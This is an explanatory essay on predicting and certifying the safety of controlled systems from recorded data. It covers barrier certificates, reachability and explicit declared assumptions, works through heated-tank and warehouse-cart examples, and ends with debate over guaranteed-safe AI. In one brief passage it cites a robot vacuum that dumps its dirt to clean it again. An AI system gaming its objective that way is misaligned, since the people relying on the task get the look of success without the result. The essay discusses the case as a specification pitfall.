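# The assumptions black-box learning needs to predict controlled systems correctly

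## Predicting a controlled system from recorded data

In control engineering, black-box learning means predicting the behavior of a machine, such as a robot, vehicle or heater, from records of its inputs and outputs, without using knowledge of its internals. Engineers use it when they lack a usable model, which happens often. In their survey of the field, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) observe that available models tend to be either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use.

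When a wrong prediction can hurt someone, the engineer wants to know whether the machine can ever take a particular forbidden action. A good average fit to recorded data is not enough to determine this. The data must be combined with an assumption about the machine, and much of the theory concerns which assumption to make.

### States, inputs and closed loops

A controlled system is one whose next state depends on its present state and on an input that a controller chooses. The state is whatever list of numbers fixes what can happen next. For a tank of water with an electric heater the temperature may be enough, while a car needs at least its position, speed and heading. The input is what the controller can set, such as the heater's power. If time runs in steps, one equation covers the whole arrangement:

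x⁺ = f(x, u)

Here x is the current state, u is the input, x⁺ is the state one step later, and f is the rule, usually unknown, that determines x⁺ from x and u. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives f a third argument for noise, meaning disturbances that nobody chooses.

A controller is a rule, u = π(x), that turns the present state into an input. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy. Substituting this rule into x⁺ = f(x, u) gives x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), which we can write as g(x) because it depends only on the state. The function g describes the closed loop, which is the system and its controller running together, each responding to the other. Changing the controller changes g, even though the machine and f stay the same.

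Brunke and colleagues assume that the engineer can measure the state directly, perhaps with some noise, although real sensors often miss part of it. Each record then consists of a state, an input and the state that followed.

### What a safety question asks

A safety analysis is a procedure for deciding whether the closed loop can ever enter a set of forbidden states from any state in a given starting set.

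The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states under the rule g. If this set does not overlap the forbidden region, the system is safe. The exact set is hard to compute, so analysts usually compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set does not overlap the forbidden region, neither does the true set. If it does overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the system cannot reach.

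Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) apply the same idea backwards in time in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*. They start from the forbidden states and look for every state from which the system will enter one within a time limit, whatever the controller does.

The other tool is the barrier certificate, a function B of the state that spares the analyst from tracing trajectories at all. Picture a landscape in which B is the altitude. The starting states lie at or below sea level, the forbidden states lie above it, and no single step of the closed loop leads from the low ground to the high. A trajectory that begins low must then stay low for ever. In symbols:

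- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every forbidden state;
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(g(x)) ≤ 0.

Samari and colleagues write that the usual version has a stricter last condition, which does not allow B to increase at any step. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) credits barrier certificates to Prajna and colleagues, who adapted them from Lyapunov functions, the standard way to prove that a system settles down.

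The literature looks inconsistent on whether every safe system has a certificate. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) calls the existence of a certificate necessary and sufficient for safety, whereas *Barrier Certificates Revisited* calls it only sufficient. The stronger claim holds for a deterministic loop in discrete time with no restriction on B, because whenever the system is safe, setting B to 0 on the reachable set and 1 everywhere else satisfies all three conditions. But writing down that function requires already knowing the reachable set. In practice, people search a limited family of functions, such as polynomials, and failing to find a certificate there doesn't settle whether the system is safe.

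### A tank and eleven readings

In a simple example, a tank of water runs under a fixed controller. Its temperature x is scaled so that it starts between 0 and 1, cannot fall below 0, and is unsafe above 1. An engineer brings the tank to eleven temperatures in turn, runs the closed loop for one step from each, and measures the next temperature without noise.

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
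|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁺ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The tank may start anywhere in the safe range, so it can overheat if and only if g(x) > 1 for some temperature x between 0 and 1. If there is no such x, every step from the safe range stays in that range, and B(x) = x − 1 is a barrier certificate.

The record covers only a few steps of the tank's behavior, though its highest reading, 0.93, looks comfortable. A tank that starts at 0 goes to 0.70 and then to 0.91, but the engineer took no reading at 0.91, so the record doesn't show the next level. A tank that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.75, and the record doesn't show what happens after that.

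### Two routes from data to a verdict

The older and more familiar approach is indirect. An engineer fits a model to the data, then analyses the model as if it were the machine. When the goal is to choose a control, *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* (2021) writes this approach as two nested optimisation problems, where the inner one fits the model and the outer one uses it. For the tank, an engineer could join the eleven readings with straight lines. This model peaks at 0.93, so anyone who analyses it competently will conclude that it is safe. The tank is also safe if the model's error never exceeds 0.07, but the data in the table don't guarantee that.

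Samari and colleagues see this mismatch between model and machine as the weak point of the indirect route. The mismatch is hard to quantify, and most well-established methods for fitting models are for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the input.

In the direct approach, the analyst skips the model, writes down the conditions that a certificate must satisfy, and substitutes the recorded transitions for the unknown g. For the tank, with B(x) = x − 1, the third condition becomes eleven inequalities: 0.70 − 1 ≤ 0, 0.75 − 1 ≤ 0, and so on. All eleven hold, but the condition must hold at every temperature between 0 and 1, so the analyst still needs a reason to extend it from the eleven temperatures to the rest. Samari and colleagues call a result that justifies this extension an out-of-sample guarantee, and they treat it as the central challenge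 for direct methods.

The choice between direct and indirect methods may matter less than the amount of debate suggests. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) develop direct methods, which they find appealing because they can design a controller without first building a model. They also concede that their methods could be restated indirectly, by describing all the systems that fit the data as a model plus a margin of uncertainty, and they doubt that the distinction is the fundamental one. In their view, the important question is whether the data contain enough information for the task. The tank example supports this view, because the indirect route lacks a bound on the model's error and the direct route lacks a bound on what g does between readings, which is nearly the same missing information.

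Some methods fit neither description well. Chilakamarri and colleagues query a simulator for next states and train a neural network on the results. The network estimates a quantity in the reachability equation, the fastest rate at which any input could improve the system's margin from failure. It does not predict the next state, so it is not a model of the system.

### Searching a simulator for failures

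Black-box safety validation has a different aim from predicting a system's behavior. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The survey focuses mainly on falsification, the search for a disturbance that makes the system violate a stated requirement. A falsification algorithm runs a simulator repeatedly, often scoring each run by how close it came to a violation and using the scores to steer later runs closer to one. The search needs to find only one violation, so it doesn't have to predict how the system behaves elsewhere.

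Tools that search for inputs that make a system break a requirement are well developed, and a yearly competition compares them. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight entrants and a set of shared problems. In one, the tools look for throttle and brake signals that push a car with an automatic transmission to a speed of 120 or more within 20 seconds. In another, they look for a starting attitude from which an F-16's collision-avoidance controller lets the aircraft hit the ground. A search stops when it finds a failing input or runs out of budget. Budgets differ between tools, with up to 1,500 simulations of the original model per trial for ARIsTEO and only 100 for CRLFal. The organisers then check that each submitted input breaks the requirement.

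A search that found nothing cannot be checked in a comparable way. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) argued that testing software can show that bugs are present but can never show that they are absent. He added that testing is all one can do with a black box, and concluded that programmers must look inside. Black-box learning does not use the system's internal structure, so it relies on an assumption instead.

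ARIsTEO searches for failures in models that take hours to simulate once. It fits a faster substitute model to sampled inputs and outputs, searches the substitute for failures, and tests each one it finds on the original model. If a failure does not occur in the original, the tool refines the substitute, so the substitute's error wastes time. In a safety analysis, the same error could lead someone to approve a dangerous machine, with no later step to catch it.

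Corso and colleagues say that confidence grows with the number of failure-free runs, which is right in a statistical sense. A system that fails in one run out of a hundred will get through 300 independent runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. But this is evidence about how often the system fails when the runs are chosen in one particular way, and it doesn't establish that the system can never fail.

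### What a verdict of "safe" can mean

An analysis is sound if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe when its assumptions hold. A sound analysis may still fail to show that a safe system is safe, and one that always returned "cannot tell" would be sound but useless. If an assumption is false, even a sound analysis may classify an unsafe system as safe.

A verdict may cover every state or only most of them. Brunke and colleagues similarly divide safety requirements into three levels. The strictest are hard constraints, which the system must satisfy at all times. Next are constraints that it must satisfy with at least a stated probability. The weakest are constraints that the designer only encourages the system to satisfy, for example by penalizing violations.

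Guarantees from sampled data often have the probabilistic form, with a second probability wrapped around the first. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, write it for an estimated reachable set R̂ as

P^N(V(R̂) > ε) ≤ β

V(R̂) is the probability that a fresh trajectory ends outside the estimate, and ε is the largest probability of this that the user will tolerate. The outer probability P^N is taken over the draw of the N samples, and β limits the chance that the draw produces an estimate worse than ε. If an engineer drew the tank's starting temperatures uniformly at random and obtained this guarantee with ε = 0.01, there could still be a band of temperatures, one hundredth of the starting range wide, from which the tank overheats every time.

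Data-driven reachability guarantees need not be probabilistic. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026), for example, aims to compute sets that enclose every trajectory consistent with the data and a bound on the noise. Dietrich and colleagues therefore generalize too far when they distinguish data-driven reachability, with its probabilistic coverage, from model-based reachability, which covers all trajectories.

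Samari and colleagues warn against a related confusion between two sources of randomness, the system itself and the choice of samples. If cold water flows into a tank at random moments, the tank may overheat on one day and not on another from the same starting temperature, even if the engineer knows f perfectly. When test states are picked at random, a guarantee is probabilistic even for a deterministic system, because a different draw would have given different data. A single guarantee may involve both sources. For example, an engineer may have 99.9% confidence, with respect to the draw of the data, that the tank stays below its limit with probability at least 0.99.

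The tank with eleven readings involves neither kind of chance, because its readings are free of noise and the engineer chose the temperatures on a regular grid. Either some temperature between two of the readings sends the tank above 1 or none does, so the verdict has a probability only if someone supplies a prior belief about the shape of the curve.

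## Why recorded data alone cannot show that a system is safe

Many curves pass through the tank's eleven readings, and an engineer cannot tell from the readings alone which one the tank follows. The engineer could conclude from them that the tank is safe only if every one of these curves stayed below 1, and some do not.

### The consistent set

The consistent set contains every system that fits the recorded data and satisfies the declared assumption. A declared assumption is a condition on the system or the data, with its numbers, that the analysis takes as an input. A general form of the idea comes from van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*. They start from a model class Σ, a set of candidate systems that they take to include the real one. Σ_D is the part of Σ that could have generated the data D, and Σ_P is the part that has some property P, such as being safe.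 An engineer can conclude that the real system has the property only if

Σ_D ⊆ Σ_P

that is, only if every system that could have generated the data has it. The model class plays the part of the declared assumption. If the engineer declares nothing, Σ contains every function there is.

A sound analysis can answer "safe" only when every member of the consistent set is safe. Suppose an analysis answers "safe" although one member is unsafe. That member satisfies the assumption and could have produced the same record. If it were the real machine, the analysis would receive the same inputs and wrongly answer "safe", so the analysis is not sound.

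The engineer does not need to know which of the systems that fit the data is the real one if they all have the property in question. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example with a two-number state, one input and two recorded steps. Six numbers define a linear system of this size, and the data leave two of them completely open. Whatever values those two take, the system is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that the system is linear and the measurements are free of noise. Without linearity, two recorded steps would show almost nothing about how the system responds elsewhere.

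### The argument and its counterexample

The case against relying on data alone has four premises:

1. The record contains finitely many transitions.
2. The closed loop can enter states that are not in the record.
3. Whether the loop is safe depends on how it responds in those states.
4. If nothing restricts the system, every response in those states fits the record.

Some of the system responses that fit the recorded data lead to a forbidden state. The data cannot rule these responses out, so no sound analysis of the data alone can show that the system is safe.

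The fourth premise is almost a matter of logic, because a function's values at some points do not limit its values at others. The second premise can fail when a finite record covers everything a system will do. For example, an engineer can test a digital lock in all forty of its states. Similarly, a deterministic loop that starts from one known state and returns exactly to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever, so a finite record can cover all its behavior. Even in these cases, the engineer assumes that the recorded state is complete and that the rule does not change with time. The second premise usually holds for machines that have continuous temperatures, positions and speeds and can start from anywhere in a range.

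One counterexample for the tank is a curve that joins the readings with straight lines as before, except between 0.5 and 0.6, where it climbs from 0.93 to 1.2 at x = 0.55 and comes down again. This curve passes through all eleven readings, but a tank that starts at 0.55 overheats in one step. The curve has no jumps, and its steep sides have a slope of 5.4. It is not physically far-fetched, since it requires a rise of 0.65 in one step, from 0.55 to 1.2, and the record already contains a rise of 0.70, from the coldest starting temperature. A controller fault that switched the heater to full power in a narrow band of temperatures might produce a similar curve.

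Taking 101 evenly spaced readings would catch this particular spike, because one falls at 0.55. But a narrower spike still fits between two neighbouring readings. If both readings are 0.93, the spike's sides have a slope of 54, or 540 with 1,001 readings. More readings make the remaining counterexamples steeper, which helps only an engineer who knows how steep the tank's response can be.

A new controller may also choose a different input at state x than the old one did, and a transition recorded there gives the value of f(x, u) only for the old controller's input. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024), which deals with whether a system settles down, describes the crux as knowing f at a limited number of points when the analysis needs it at others. The paper calls a continuity assumption "inevitable". That is too strong, because for some systems a known ordering of trajectories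 can replace a limit on steepness, as Samari and colleagues note. Continuity would also not be enough without a numerical limit on steepness, because the spike in the tank's curve is continuous. The paper goes on to assume Lipschitz continuity, which does limit the slope.

Other control researchers make the general point in passing. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) write in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that the kind of safe learning they want is impossible without further assumptions. They explain that a slight change of controller can drastically change how a discontinuous system behaves, and that a learner must generalize to unvisited, possibly dangerous states to enlarge its safe region. Brunke and colleagues hold that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. Neither paper proves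 the general point, but the four premises are enough to prove it for verdicts that cover every state.

### How the no-free-lunch theorem differs

This argument is related to the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem is about averages. *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training data. Roughly, it shows that for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many target functions. This holds for certain error measures, such as the number of wrong labels.

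Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner sees the correct labels for six kinds and must predict the other two. The four possible labelings of those two all fit what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two labelings, and neither right under the fourth. Every learner's average error across the four labelings is therefore one half.

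Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing between learning methods by their accuracy on data held back from training. The theorem implies that, averaged over all functions, it does no better than anti-cross-validation, which picks the least accurate method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all functions equally assumes the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. This assumption makes learning impossible from the outset, and they find no good reason to accept it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the uniform weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world.

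The safety argument does not depend on this dispute because it does not average over functions. If even one function that fits the data predicts overheating, a verdict of "safe" is unsound, however rare such functions may be. The spike may well be too improbable to worry about, but that judgment relies on a probability distribution over curves, which the eleven readings did not provide.

A weaker theorem makes no claim about the average over target functions. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses the average to prove a result of this kind. If a learner's expected error is at least a quarter when the target is a random function, then its expected error must be at least that large for some particular function. This result is closer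 to the safety argument, which needs only one bad case. But the bad case in the theorem is a function on which the learner is often wrong, whereas a system can be unsafe because of a single input. For example, a tank that overheats from exactly one starting temperature is unsafe, yet a model that is wrong only about that temperature has an error rate of zero under any smooth distribution of test points.

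### Real systems are not arbitrary

An engineer may find the temperature spike absurd because water heats gradually, controllers are mostly well behaved, and nobody has to prepare for every mathematically possible function. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about the tank that did not come from the eleven readings.

The claim that real systems are not arbitrary is too vague to use in a safety analysis until somebody adds a number. It resembles the weaker of two assumptions of machine learning that Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, following Giraud-Carrier and Provost. The weak assumption is that some learning problems are more probable than others, and the strong one is that the learner knows, at least roughly, which ones. Suppose an engineer can vouch that a tank's next temperature changes by at most 1 unit for each unit of change in its present temperature. Every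 present temperature in the range is within 0.05 of a recorded one, and no recorded next temperature is above 0.93, so the next temperature cannot exceed 0.98 and the tank is safe. If the engineer can vouch only for a limit of 6, the system is still "not arbitrary", but the next temperature could follow a curve that fits every reading and spikes to an unsafe level between them.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also requires a known numerical limit on steepness to extend data to nearby states, though the limit need not be tight. The paper defends this requirement as reasonable because many methods exist for estimating such a limit from data. For the tank, that defence would be circular. The steepest slope between neighbouring readings is 0.5 whether or not there is a spike at 0.55, so an estimate based on these readings needs its own assumption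 about what happens between them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald favor a local view, in which a learner's assumptions need support only for the problem at hand. The engineer therefore does not have to answer Hume by showing that nature in general is regular, which would be much harder. For a heater, the support might come from its power rating or from tests of its switching hardware.

### Guarantees that assume nothing about the function

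Some guarantees need no limit on steepness, an apparent exception to the argument. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) agree that strong guarantees are "generally infeasible" when constants such as Lipschitz constants are unknown, and they aim for a weaker "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. They show that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, if the procedure accepts, then for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states, the system stays in the safe set at the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂.

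The proofs allow any function, but they require independent samples from the same distribution used to measure the fraction of states. The guarantee would not apply if an engineer tested the tank mostly at convenient temperatures. The conclusion is also weaker, since it leaves out a fraction α₁ of the states and covers only a single step. For both reasons, it falls outside the four premises, which concern verdicts about every state and all later times.

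Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee afresh at each step while the system runs, and they acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe. The remaining risk depends on which states the closed loop visits. Suppose the tank follows the straight-line curve again, without the spike at 0.55, except that the temperature jumps to 1.2 from anywhere between 0.885 and 0.895. No reading falls in that band, so the new curve fits the recorded data. The band is one hundredth of the range, so a guarantee with α₁ = 0.01 is true of this tank. But this curve draws the temperature towards 0.891. From any starting temperature, the tank is in the band within three steps and then overheats, so every run fails even though the guarantee holds for 99% of states.

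### Accuracy on held-out data

People usually check a learned model by testing it on data that was not used to fit it. Wolpert regards this practice as a formal version of the scientific method, and observes that nobody disputes the assumption behind it, although it is very hard to write down. If the test points are independent draws from a distribution, the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error under that distribution, which is often what the user wants to know.

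Average test error can be badly misleading about safety. Suppose the engineer fits the straight-line model to the tank with the hidden band and tests it at fresh, uniformly random temperatures. The model is exact outside the band and wrong by about 0.31 inside it, so its average error is about 0.003. That is far smaller than the 0.07 gap between the highest reading and the limit, yet the tank overheats on every run. A test at 100 temperatures has about a 37% chance of missing the band, in which case the measured error is exactly zero. Reporting the largest error instead of the average would help only if a test point landed in the band.

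The engineer might do better to test with data from ordinary runs of the tank, since these go straight to the dangerous band and would reveal it at once. But this test would tend to miss the original spike at 0.55. A tank with that curve is at 0.70 or above after its first step, so it is at 0.55 only when somebody starts it there, and years of records from ordinary runs might not include that temperature.

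## Giving the assumptions to the safety analysis as explicit inputs

The engineer can write down an assumption about the untested temperatures, with its numbers, and give it to the analysis together with the data. Otherwise, the assumption can be left in the software as a default setting or a choice of model that few people look at.

### Three inputs and two verdicts

With a written assumption, a safety analysis becomes a procedure with three inputs:

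- the data, meaning the recorded transitions;
- the declared assumption, for example that the next temperature changes by at most L units for each unit of change in the present one;
- the safety requirement, which names the starting states, the forbidden states and the period that the verdict must cover.

The procedure returns "certified" if it proves that every system in the consistent set meets the requirement, and "not certified" otherwise. A safe machine can still be "not certified", because the consistent set may contain a dangerous system other than the real one, or the procedure may have run out of time before it finished a proof.

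For the tank, the result of the safety analysis depends on L. The highest possible next temperature is halfway between the two readings of 0.93, at 0.5 and 0.6. There it can reach 0.93 + 0.05L, which stays within the limit of 1 as long as L is no more than 1.4. With the same eleven readings and the same requirement, the analysis therefore certifies the tank for L = 1.4 but not for L = 1.5.

Weakening an assumption means admitting more systems. As before, Σ is the set of systems that the declared assumption allows, and Σ_D is the consistent set. If the engineer replaces Σ with a larger set Σ′, then

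Σ_D ⊆ Σ′_D

because every system that satisfied the old assumption and fitted the data still does both. If every system in the larger consistent set is safe, every system in the smaller one is safe too. So a certificate that holds under the weaker assumption also holds under the stronger one, and a move to a weaker assumption can withdraw a certificate but cannot create one. New readings work in the opposite direction, since they can only remove systems from the consistent set.

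This reasoning assumes an ideal procedure that finds every proof. A real solver may succeed with a weak, simple assumption but time out on a stronger, more complicated one. An assumption can also be so strong that it contradicts the data. The tank's first few readings rise with a slope of 0.5, so L = 0.4 leaves the consistent set empty. Every member of an empty set is trivially safe, so the procedure would return "certified" unless it first checked for an empty set and rejected the inputs.

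### The if-then form and its two ways of failing

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) gives the general form of such verification theorems: if the environment satisfies φ, then the behavior satisfies ψ. For a black-box learner, φ combines the declared assumption with the claim that the data are a true record of the system, and ψ is the safety requirement.

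The survey gives two ways a verified system can still turn out badly. First, φ may be false in the real world, so that the system breaks the requirement ψ. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the machine. Second, the system may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways people find highly undesirable. The survey's example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do so by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again, so the requirement should have been about the state of the floor.

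Satisfying ψ can be worthless when φ is false. Suppose the tank's requirement ψ is that the thermometer never reads above 1, and the declared assumption φ includes that the thermometer is accurate. The requirement is reasonable under that assumption, but if the thermometer sticks at 0.9, the system still meets the requirement while the water boils.

According to the survey, no proof can rule out a badly chosen ψ, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. The difficulty with φ is that a robot's designers know its environment only in part, whereas programmers judge ordinary software against a fixed and known model of the computer. The survey suggests that it may be practical to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which avoids modelling the real environment. But this guarantee covers only how the system acts on its knowledge,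 so a vehicle with no information that the road is wet could brake correctly for a dry road and still crash.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

An engineer who leaves the assumption off the list of inputs is still making an assumption. The straight-line model of the tank peaks at 0.93, and a single polynomial of degree ten fitted through all eleven readings also peaks at about 0.93. This agreement shows only that the two methods fill gaps in a similar way. Neither would produce a spike at 0.55 from these readings, even if the real tank had one, so the matching peaks do not confirm that the tank is safe.

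Most learning software contains choices of this kind. A neural network's architecture (the number and arrangement of its units) and the point at which training stops both affect which curves it fits easily. Kernel methods use a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should agree, usually with a length scale that many packages set by default. A simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include. If they left out the controller fault that switches the heater to full power, no simulated run will produce it. An engineer can accept all these choices without deciding to rely on them for the tank's safety, or even noticing that its safety depends on them.

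Training data can also introduce assumptions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, an assumption nobody had declared. The report also says that nearly all such systems assume a form of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get a response between their two responses. Safety depends on this assumption because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. The report uses "between" informally, and adds that some learning algorithms inherently have difficulty behaving this way.

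For the tank, that assumption can be written as a number, such as the limit of 0.07 on the straight-line model's error. Stating the limit allows checks that are impossible with a default nobody knows about. An engineer can ask a heater specialist whether 0.07 is believable, which is much more useful than asking whether the software is good. The specialist might know that the relay sometimes sticks near its switching point. The engineer can also vary the limit to see when the verdict changes, and can use a program called a runtime monitor to check the assumption during operation by comparing each new reading with the limit.

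The engineer cannot take the limit on the slope from the same readings, for the reason already given. Declaring a limit of 1.5 also leads to the certificate being refused, while a model with the assumption hidden in its settings gives a reassuring curve every time. A team under pressure to ship a product therefore has some reason to prefer the model with the hidden assumption.

### A specimen list for a small vehicle

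The list below is for an imaginary battery-powered cart that carries parts along warehouse aisles and must stop before it hits anything. The numbers are illustrative.

| Input | Entry | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6,000 transitions, 0.1 seconds apart, each with speed, brake command and next speed | Logs from one cart over three weeks |
| State | Speed and brake command determine the next speed, apart from the disturbance below | Repeated runs with hot and cold brakes |
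| Steepness | A change of 1 m/s in present speed changes the next speed by at most 1.2 m/s | Motor and brake specifications |
| Disturbance | At most 0.02 m/s per step | Bench tests |
| Distance sensor | Error of at most 0.1 m | Calibration |
| Delay | Full braking starts within 0.2 seconds after the measured distance falls to 1.6 m | Timing tests |
| Controller | Version 3, with no later changes | Change log |
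| Operating conditions | Dry, level concrete; speed up to 2 m/s; load up to 20 kg; 5 to 35 °C; obstacles that stand still | Warehouse rules and the conditions of the logged runs |
| Requirement | A cart that starts at least 3 m from an obstacle, at no more than 2 m/s, never touches it | Site safety policy |

Suppose the data and the declared limits together imply that full braking slows the cart by at least 2 m/s every second. From its top speed of 2 m/s, the cart travels up to 0.4 m before the brakes act and another 1 m while they stop it. Sensor error adds 0.1 m, for a total of 1.5 m. This is less than the 1.6 m at which the controller reacts, so the procedure certifies the cart.

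On a wet floor the brakes might slow the cart by only 1.5 m/s every second. The cart would then need about 1.83 m to stop and would hit the obstacle. This could happen even if all 6,000 recorded transitions were correct and the sensor and controller worked as declared. The certificate never covered a wet floor, and a warehouse manager could learn this only from the line for operating conditions.

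If the engineer restricts the cart to dry concrete, the assumption has to hold only there, so fewer systems remain in the consistent set and a certificate is easier to obtain. But the certificate then covers fewer situations, and somebody has to keep the cart within them. Restricting the analysis to obstacles that stand still excludes a person who steps into the aisle. This is a serious gap for a warehouse with people in it, though the list makes the gap easy to notice.

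The National Academies hold that a system's safety can be guaranteed only while it stays within its operational domain, their term for these conditions. Ideally, a detector would recognise when the system has left the domain and keep it from operating. A car designed to drive itself on freeways in daytime and good weather could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for darkness and fog. But a detector that relies on machine learning will make mistakes of its own, which can threaten safety. The list for a cart with a wet-floor sensor therefore also needs to include the largest patch of water the sensor can miss.

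Even a perfect detector would not cover everything, because unfamiliar things also appear within the permitted conditions. The report calls such settings open worlds and gives novel vehicles and diseases as examples. Systems can look for novelty by comparing a new object with the kinds they already know, but a network learns to represent only the features that helped it in training or that varied in its training data. If a new object differs in some other way, the system can miss the difference.

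### The same demand in AI safety

Research on advanced AI also calls for written assumptions, although the "environment" there may include people and whole economies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification under that model. The world model serves as the declared assumption and the specification as the requirement. Because the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, the world model must also represent where it applies and how uncertain it is.

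Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built the system.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 uses a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
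- At level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models.
- At level 4, a formal proof connects the model to the laws of physics.
- Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 has the advantage of assuming nothing about the world that could be false, but few useful requirements can meet it. The requirement "the controller never commands more than half power" can hold in every world, provided the computer works. But some possible tanks overheat at half power, so the requirement "the tank never overheats" cannot hold in every world. Requirements about physical outcomes usually need a level below 5.

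The proposal also allows for a world model that is sometimes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe relative to the model for n steps, then the real system is safe for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With the cart's ten steps per second and ε = 0.001, this bound falls to about 37% after 100 seconds. To keep it at 99% for an eight-hour shift, ε would have to be around 3.5 in a hundred million. The formula accounts for doubt about the model, but it adds ε to the declared assumptions, and an ε this small is hard to achieve.

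The machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich has suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers could then measure progress by how much they shrink the assumptions. In the tank example, they would try to keep the certificate while enlarging the set of systems that Σ allows.

The National Academies report says that machine learning theory has traditionally assumed that the distribution of inputs and the dynamics of the system stay the same. In real applications, it says, these inevitably change, and the algorithms based on that theory break down. One remedy it mentions is to learn from data what a realistic change looks like, such as a change in the weather, and then verify the system for changes of that kind. The resulting guarantee holds under specific assumptions about the environment. A learned description of fog, for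 example, would be one of these assumptions and would need checking like the others.

### The dispute over models of the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will be able to build and check good enough models of the world for the most important threats. He writes that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusions about the physical world are only as good as the model. For example, engineers used a formal tool called PropCheck to show that software bugs would not cause a failure in the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof did not cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

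Dickson thinks biology is far harder. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The virus simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google scientists needed years of work and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson concludes that people may at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's physical behavior over short periods.

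A reader's comment published with Dickson's essay objects that the proposals he criticises would not require a proof that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless to humans. A more modest goal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Proving this requires a model of the machine and a list of sequences, but not a simulation of the human body.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. It mainly replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, not what it will be, and this is enough if the requirement is to stay below 60. A model that allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation. It doesn't need complete data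 about starting conditions, since it can cover a whole range of them.

This reply successfully rebuts the demand for a complete simulation. The tank is a smaller example, since a limit of 1.4 on the slope similarly certifies it without anyone knowing the true curve. But "below 50" is still a claim about the real system, and somebody has to check it. The reply also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers approximated the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most human players. As the reply notes, this approximation has no certified error bound, so the robot shows that a model can be useful but offers little evidence that people can establish sound ones.

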